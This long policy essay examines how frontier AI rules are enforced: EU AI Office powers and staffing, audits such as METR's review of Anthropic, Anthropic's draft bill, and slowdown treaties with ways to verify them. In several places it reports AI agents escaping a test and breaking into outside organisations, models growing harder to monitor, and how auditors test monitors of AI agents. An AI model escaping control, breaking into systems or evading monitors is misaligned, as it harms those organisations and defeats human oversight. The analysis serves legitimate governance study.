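Samwald and colleagues state that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Code does save both sides work, because the developer knows what to submit and officials can compare reports that cover the same points in the same order. If a company refuses to sign, the Office has to do more work to reach the same judgement, so European taxpayers bear part of the cost of its refusal.

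### Powers and penalties

The Office can demand information and documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk under Article 93. The largest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is therefore €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Suppose that delaying a model until its safety tests were finished would lose the company €300 million. If money were its only concern, it would wait only if it saw at least a 20 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine. In California, even the certainty of a fine for one violation would not be enough to make it wait.

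The Commission can also take a model off the market. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would hurt even a rich developer, but the developer could still train the model further or sell it outside the EU, and a recall would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

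Using these powers may have costs that the Office's budget doesn't show, such as American retaliation. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports this and an open letter in which researchers and campaigners argue that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. If developers think that fear of American retaliation will stop the Commission from fining them, the expected penalty will be small, and a ceiling of 3 per cent won't deter them much.

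### Duties first, enforcement a year later

The Act's legislators didn't assume that every developer would comply, so they put fines and the power to withdraw models into the same law as the duties. But they didn't fit the duties to the enforcer's capacity, and they let the duties start before anyone could enforce them. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Enforcement was to follow one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

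During the first year, the Office depended on cooperation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls the Office's approach in that period very cooperative. The extra year for older models probably matters less than it seems, because frontier developers replace their best models quickly.

In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter say they wrote it assuming it would apply to only about five to fifteen providers. They could ask for long, detailed reports because few would have to be written and read.

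Soares reports that the Office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. If the compliance and safety teams watched only the most advanced developers, they would have five to fourteen people for each. That compares very well with American workplace inspectors in the 1980s, but the compliance team must also oversee many less advanced providers, and the safety team needs people who can test models as well as the developers' own researchers can.

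The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). At an assumed €150,000 a year per post, the two existing teams cost about €11 million a year and a staff of 160 would cost €24 million. That is in the same range as the estimate for the stronger regulator proposed in California.

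Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the open letter, wants the Office to concentrate its existing staff on the few companies with the most capable models, starting with an area such as cyber risk and without waiting for a major incident. This suits a market with few developers, where the danger depends mostly on the least careful one, provided that the Office can identify that developer.

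### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty providers on 24 August 2026, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office. These companies resemble the target group in Liu's model of pollution inspections, but staying out of talks is a weaker sign of danger than high emissions, and a company may attend every meeting and still run careless tests.

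In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. A regulator that had to rely on such disclosures could have complained but not compelled an answer.

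*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November, it had announced no fine or recall. An open letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to use its other powers as well, from evaluations to removal from the market.

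The Act may not cover the break-ins. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, and the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Code does cover development before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but it can't extend the Office's legal powers. A rule that begins at release is easier to enforce, because officials can see when a company releases a model. But it gives them the least authority over what happens inside the company, where developers run their newest models first.

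### The delay for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported. The amendment left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place.

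The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, saying that the technical standards and other help companies needed to comply weren't ready. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the changes as simplification. Critics explain the delay in less technical terms. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act down, and that shortages of staff and money had hampered its enforcement.

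The official reason for the delay, that standards were missing, is reasonable. Without an agreed way to test a hiring system for bias, neither a willing company nor an inspector can be sure whether the company complies. Writing the standards is part of the cost of enforcement, and the original timetable allowed too little time for it. But the delay left companies that had spent money to meet the 2026 deadline no better off than those that had waited, so more may wait next time. A legislature could reduce this problem by postponing only the requirements that depend on missing standards.

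### Whose definition of safety?

For frontier models, the EU avoided a similar wait by letting developers supply much of the standard themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Martino Lena argues that the Office therefore enforces the law against definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they can present these decisions as technical when they are partly value judgements.

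She takes one example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This cautious choice may make the model look more dangerous than it is. The report also says that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment. Martino Lena thinks that both decisions may be defensible, but better science couldn't have settled either, and nothing obliged OpenAI to identify them as judgement calls.

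Other research supports part of her argument. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks often don't explain how the company defines risk or why it chose its thresholds. Ziosi was also a vice-chair for the Code. It requires signatories to justify their limits, but Martino Lena objects that they can still decide how much justification is enough.

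The Code defines "best practice" as what the providers of these models accept as best, so if they all test poorly, poor testing counts as best practice. But the Code's standard is often the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so one developer or university that finds a better test can raise the standard for everyone. That is an advantage over California's law, under which a developer has to keep only its own promises. However, a developer may hesitate to publish a better but more expensive test if the Office might then expect it to use that test every time.

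Martino Lena argues that the technology changes too fast for officials to write fixed safety standards. She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, and that each developer explain what it decided at each point and why. Officials could then see which company is the outlier. This would suit a small staff, since comparing answers to the same question takes less time than working out each company's terminology. A developer could still openly explain a lax decision, and the Office would have to be willing to reject the decision. The Act gives it grounds to do so, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the law and not from the developer's framework.

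Officials also need to know whether the answers are true. The signatories of the open letter that Uuk describes warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside the frontier developers.

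## Outside auditors and what checking compliance costs

When a government can't afford to check what developers declare, it can weaken the standard to one it can enforce, or look for a cheaper way to check. In the earlier illustration, where a regulator chose a rule and an enforcement budget together, the best standard was 2 when each unit of expected penalty cost 0.5 per developer. If cheaper checking halved that cost, the best standard would rise to about 2.7.

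Outside auditors could lower the cost of enforcement by catching more breaches. Suppose a developer can save $300 million by skipping a safety test. If the state catches one such breach in ten, it needs a fine of $3 billion to deter the developer, which is more than the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion. If auditors catch eight in ten, a fine of $375 million is enough. But a poor audit can miss a breach and give false reassurance.

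### Inspections in other industries

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared how the United States makes firms protect dangerous materials and sensitive data in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few of them worked for an AI developer at the time. They concluded that a compliance regime needs four elements: an organisation with the authority and staff to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied. The team couldn't tell which regime produced the best security, because firms publish too little about how secure they are.

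Verification was weak under HIPAA, the law that protects patients' health-care records. The law covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent, at one point to 60, or one for every 16,000 or more organisations. Complaints and security incidents rose substantially over the same period. In the early years the health department relied mostly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors that vouched for their own cybersecurity, and it now requires many of them to pass an independent assessment.

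Sixty investigators would be plenty for frontier AI, since that would allow twelve for each of five developers. Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in how much harm it could cause. Its regulator requires operators to report events that could compromise security, and focuses inspections on operators with repeated or serious problems.

Enforcement can also fail in other ways, even when there are few firms. A review of the programme for high-risk chemical plants found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and that some plants considered the standards irrelevant to them. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce it. Slow checks can also lead to noncompliance. Federal agencies may use only cloud computing services that the government has approved, but some used unapproved services when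 approvals fell behind. A developer waiting months for an auditor would be similarly tempted to go ahead without the audit.

### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine each frontier developer as a whole, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Several of the writers work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can justify.

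| Level | What the auditor relies on | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the developer, usually about one system | The best current practice, and a suitable minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the developer's own statements, covering risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, with access to the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
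| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need to see a model's inner workings, the training process, and records of how the company makes decisions and allocates computing power. They would also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change, because a developer can alter a model a week after the audit.

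These levels limit what a law can sensibly require. A statute could not sensibly require auditors to rule out deception today, because nobody can do that, even with the developer's full cooperation.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues propose using the developer's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The regulations don't add much so far. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but sets no standard for how well they must do it, and the European Code lets signatories set their own risk limits. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer kept its promises without being able to say whether they were good enough.

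Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verification for the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She works at METR, so this is partly a criticism of what people expect from her own organisation. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Developers rarely share details with competitors, so they mostly learn about each other's methods from public sources. Publication would also let independent scientists help write the standards, and would expose auditors who had been too friendly.

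Her argument is convincing where the science is missing, but it applies less to security. Auditors can already check whether a developer restricts access to its model weights, so a law could require that check now.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to appoint outside auditors by the end of 2026. Anthropic began earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines only how much faster the company is now improving its models.

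METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews. METR received data including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, and forecasts for a future model, according to its own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

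Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate from test scores alone was 1.9, but other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

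The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version. Anthropic put the acceleration below its threshold of a factor of two in the public report, but Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private one, writing that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work. Assuming each costs $400,000 a year, the assessment cost METR about $210,000 in staff time, not counting the time Anthropic's staff spent on it. A complete audit would be far larger. If it took twenty studies of this size, and auditors carried out the audit twice a year at each of five developers, they would need about 106 full-time staff and $42 million a year. That is less than half the cost of one $100 million training run. It may be harder to find 106 people who know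 enough about frontier models and don't work for the companies that train them.

### When the audited company can refuse

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR said that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

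Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. Publishing methods for speeding up AI research would help its competitors and could make the AI race more dangerous. But a developer that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers couldn't tell the difference. They have to trust METR's assurance that it has described every important redaction.

Two months earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants.

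The assessment partly answers the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, because METR published a finding that suggested Anthropic's August report was too reassuring. It doesn't answer the charge that METR lacks authority, because METR needs Anthropic's consent for its next assessment. A developer that expected a bad result could decline to be assessed, so voluntary audits will tend to cover developers that expect good results.

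Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with a legal right of access could then check whether the redactions protected real secrets. In the United States, where no agency has that job, Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the evidence once, but audits have to be repeated whenever the models change.

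### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A charity can meet that condition for an occasional study. Regular audits of the whole industry would need a steadier source of money, most obviously the developers.

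An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. This problem could be worse in AI than in accounting because there are so few clients. An accounting firm with a thousand clients can afford to lose one, but an auditor that earns its income equally from five frontier developers loses a fifth of it if one leaves, and the other four will know why that developer left.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable opinion, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, which would give developers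 a reason to take part. Brundage and colleagues also recommend research to make the two highest levels of assurance possible, and they consider it urgent to find other ways to pay auditors. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund and the oversight body could assign the auditors, so that no developer could dismiss a strict one.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body for AI modelled on self-regulation in American finance. The main example there is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members pay for it and a government agency supervises it. Such a body can hire experts at industry salaries and doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. But its members would include the companies with the most to lose from a strict rule,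 and each would have a lot of influence because there are only five or so of them.

The electricity industry has tried something similar. For years its own council ran voluntary reliability standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. Mitch and colleagues report that the council asked for legal powers and that Congress let it penalise companies in 2005. Even then, a review found that its cybersecurity standards fell short of recognised best practice. Mitch and colleagues expect a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers to achieve only medium-low compliance, because developers would risk little more than their reputation by staying out. Brokers can't ignore their regulator in this way, because they must be members to do business with the public. Hassabis's model would need an equivalent condition to bind a developer that preferred not to join.

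Insurers could also do the checking. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer, demand safeguards and charge careless developers more. The developer pays for the inspection through its premium, but the insurer loses money if the inspector is too lenient. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require developers that sell to the government to have explicit cover.

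Insurance works less well for the largest harms, because every policy has a limit. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. On average, it would save the public $1 billion. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the safeguard would save the insurer only $10 million, and the insurer won't offer a discount larger than that. Fines have the same weakness, because a company can pay only so much. An insurer would be a useful inspector for ordinary hacking and data loss, but a legislature worried about catastrophes would still have to set the minimum safeguards itself.

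### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department.

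The main AI safety bill already before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required | Required |
| Standards or licences for evaluators | Yes | None; evaluators certify themselves |
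| State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |
| States' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not specifically removed | Removed |
| Rules on company security, escaped models and automated research | Weaker | Stronger |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that, without licences, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't prevent this, because an auditor that earns the same fee whatever it finds can still lose the client next year. The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law each time the standards fell behind the technology.

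Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

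In June the department made Anthropic withdraw two models on evidence that the government has never published. Anthropic's draft would probably have required officials to show that evidence to a judge first. Courts can prevent expensive mistakes of that kind, but they also make each case slower and harder to win, so the government becomes less likely to stop dangerous models as well as safe ones. A law could balance these risks by letting the department suspend a model for a couple of weeks while a court examined the evidence. Anthropic's draft instead puts nearly all the risk of delay on the public, which is a strange choice when a model may be about to cause a catastrophe.

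After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

### When AI does the checking

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, two legal scholars, argue that AI will reduce the cost of complying with regulations, including regulations on AI. A legislature could therefore pass a duty that is too expensive today but takes effect once automation makes it affordable. For example, a law might require developers to search all their research records for signs of sabotage once software can do this for under $5 million a year. Developers would know years ahead what to prepare for, and the legislature wouldn't have to debate the duty again.

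In the earlier illustration, cheaper compliance is worth more than cheaper enforcement. Halving the cost of enforcement raised the best standard from 2 to about 2.7. Halving the cost of compliance would raise it to 4, because developers would also have less to gain by cheating, so the regulator could deter them with a smaller penalty.

However, somebody has to decide when the trigger has been reached. Developers know most about their own costs and would have a reason to exaggerate them. An agency could avoid relying on their figures by testing the software itself and publishing the price. Automation also helps with some duties much more than others. AI can read records and draft reports, but it can't do much to lower the price of an isolated building or of chips with special protections. AI may even make duties that cause delay more burdensome. If progress is twice as fast as before, waiting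 a month for a safety test puts a developer as far behind as waiting two months once did.

AI could also make evasion cheaper. In the model of contested fines that Heyes describes, lawyers reduce the incentive to clean up. Software that drafts legal arguments would let a developer contest more fines for the same money.

The most serious objection is that an AI auditor may have the same faults as the AI it audits. Suppose that human inspectors miss 20 per cent of breaches and an AI tool also misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss only 4 per cent. If they miss the same breaches, the second check adds nothing. Two copies of one model are likely to miss mostly the same breaches, and models from different companies may have similar faults because they were trained on similar data. Even ordinary auditing software has missed serious problems. Mitch and colleagues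 describe scanners in the payment card industry that missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious security flaws received certificates.

Auditors can't easily be independent when the best tools belong to the companies they audit. Bot Mutiny notes that METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data. That seems a small risk for routine calculations that a person can repeat. The risk would be larger if the auditor asked a model to judge whether a related model was deceptive, or used it, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, to summarise information too sensitive for people to see.

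Auditors can test how much an AI checker misses by planting breaches and counting how many it catches. METR has already red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. Auditors need to think of breaches that the monitor's designers didn't, so this work is likely to remain expensive after AI has taken over the rest.

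## Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

Breaking an agreement to slow down is harder to repair than skipping a safety test. A developer can still run a skipped test after an auditor finds out, but one that broke a slowdown agreement may already have a model that nobody else has. In 2026 many people in the industry still asked for such an agreement, or at least for the means to make one.

In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development temporarily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support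 an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask it to use them yet.

### The September proposals

In mid-September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outside evaluators confirm that they had done so, but he didn't want them to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

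His plan has three steps, and only the first is within one company's power.

| Step | Who has to take part | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | One company can do it alone | Anthropic had started; OpenAI had said it would follow |
| Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | All the leading developers, with government help where the law stands in the way | The White House accord, which doesn't limit the pace |
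| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian states | At least the United States and China | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

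Sam Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law before working on safety. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also responded favourably. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, told developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

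Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the plan fails in its details. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, and that evaluators have no such backing. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. OpenAI did delay its own.

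The government answered two weeks later with the White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that its wording leaves room for tougher federal rules later. The White House took steps towards the hotline with China during Xi Jinping's visit in September, but Trump rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). So the government took up the part of Amodei's plan that needs the least enforcement.

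### Fourteen days or ninety

In November Amodei gave specific figures for limiting the pace of AI development. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

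These figures allow an unusually direct comparison between what a company will do alone and what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

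Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that once AI starts improving itself, it needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Over six generations, the voluntary version's 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while the legal version's waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei said could make a great difference. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because a developer can continue research with its previous model while it waits. By Amodei's measure, the legal version might be enough, but the voluntary version is far too short.

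The 14 days still have some use because they will show whether a developer can keep a new model out of its own research, and an embedded evaluator could check whether it did. A legislature would want to know both before imposing a longer wait on the whole industry.

### When joining is the offence

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. Developers that agree to delay their next models come close to doing this, even if their motive is safety. They could therefore be penalized for joining a safety standard that requires such a delay, even though the standard needs them to expect a penalty if they leave.

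Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. On 18 September, within a week of his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Saying similar things in public is not by itself an agreement, so the subscribers may well lose. But the companies have to pay for their defence either way, and their lawyers will probably advise them to say less to each other.

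An actual agreement would carry a larger risk. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can usually recover three times their losses. If a joint delay cost subscribers $1 billion and the developers saw a 10 per cent chance of losing in court, the expected penalty for joining would be $300 million.

The US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies use safety talks to shut out smaller rivals or fix prices. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose rules for structuring the talks instead.

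Whether guidance is enough depends on what the companies want to do together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. Companies that share test results can still release their models whenever they like, so a regulator can probably approve the exchange without much difficulty. A promise to delay training, however, restricts competition directly. Guidance also describes only how regulators intend to act, so it doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as those in September, from suing.

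Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the slowdown itself, because companies that obey a statute don't need to agree on anything. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, describes four ways to make developers pause when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities. They could respond to public pressure, agree among themselves, hire a common auditor whose findings trigger a pause for all of them, or obey a law. The agreement and the common auditor are the most exposed to antitrust claims. Under public pressure, a developer has no assurance that its rivals will pause too. Under a law, the state would enforce the pause instead of the companies. The waiver Amodei wanted would cost taxpayers little because the companies would still do the enforcing.

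### A treaty written around what safety requires

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty meant to bind the whole world, not only American developers. They think nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would hold back its development until somebody does, possibly for decades.

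The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on a council that governs it. The treaty sorts training runs by size.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Less than 10^22 | No restriction |

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, though both laws allow larger models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the limit, so its developer could not legally train it again under the ban. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

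Better methods could eventually make any limit obsolete, so the treaty would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Coalition members would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt its work if necessary.

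"Disrupt" could mean anything from sabotage to military force. The draft goes this far because lighter penalties can fail, as a fine does against a company that can't pay it. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it decisive power won't give it up to keep its officials' visas. But acting on bad evidence would be far more serious than the mistake the Commerce Department may have made about Fable, because a false alarm over a missing shipment of chips could start a war.

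Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would also forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and they present the treaty as a goal, with stages that lead up to it.

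### How inspectors would look for a secret training run

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so most proposals for verification start with the chips, which few companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chip production with the production of nuclear equipment. Each controlled nuclear product has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

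| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A register that follows each new chip from the factory | Diversion and smuggling | Chips sold before the register began |
| Monitoring of electricity use, and intelligence work | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, or chips inside an ordinary data centre |
| Challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a suspicious site | Chips at that site | Sites nobody suspects |
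| Coded messages that a declared chip must answer in time | Chips busy with unreported work | Chips nobody has declared |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams |

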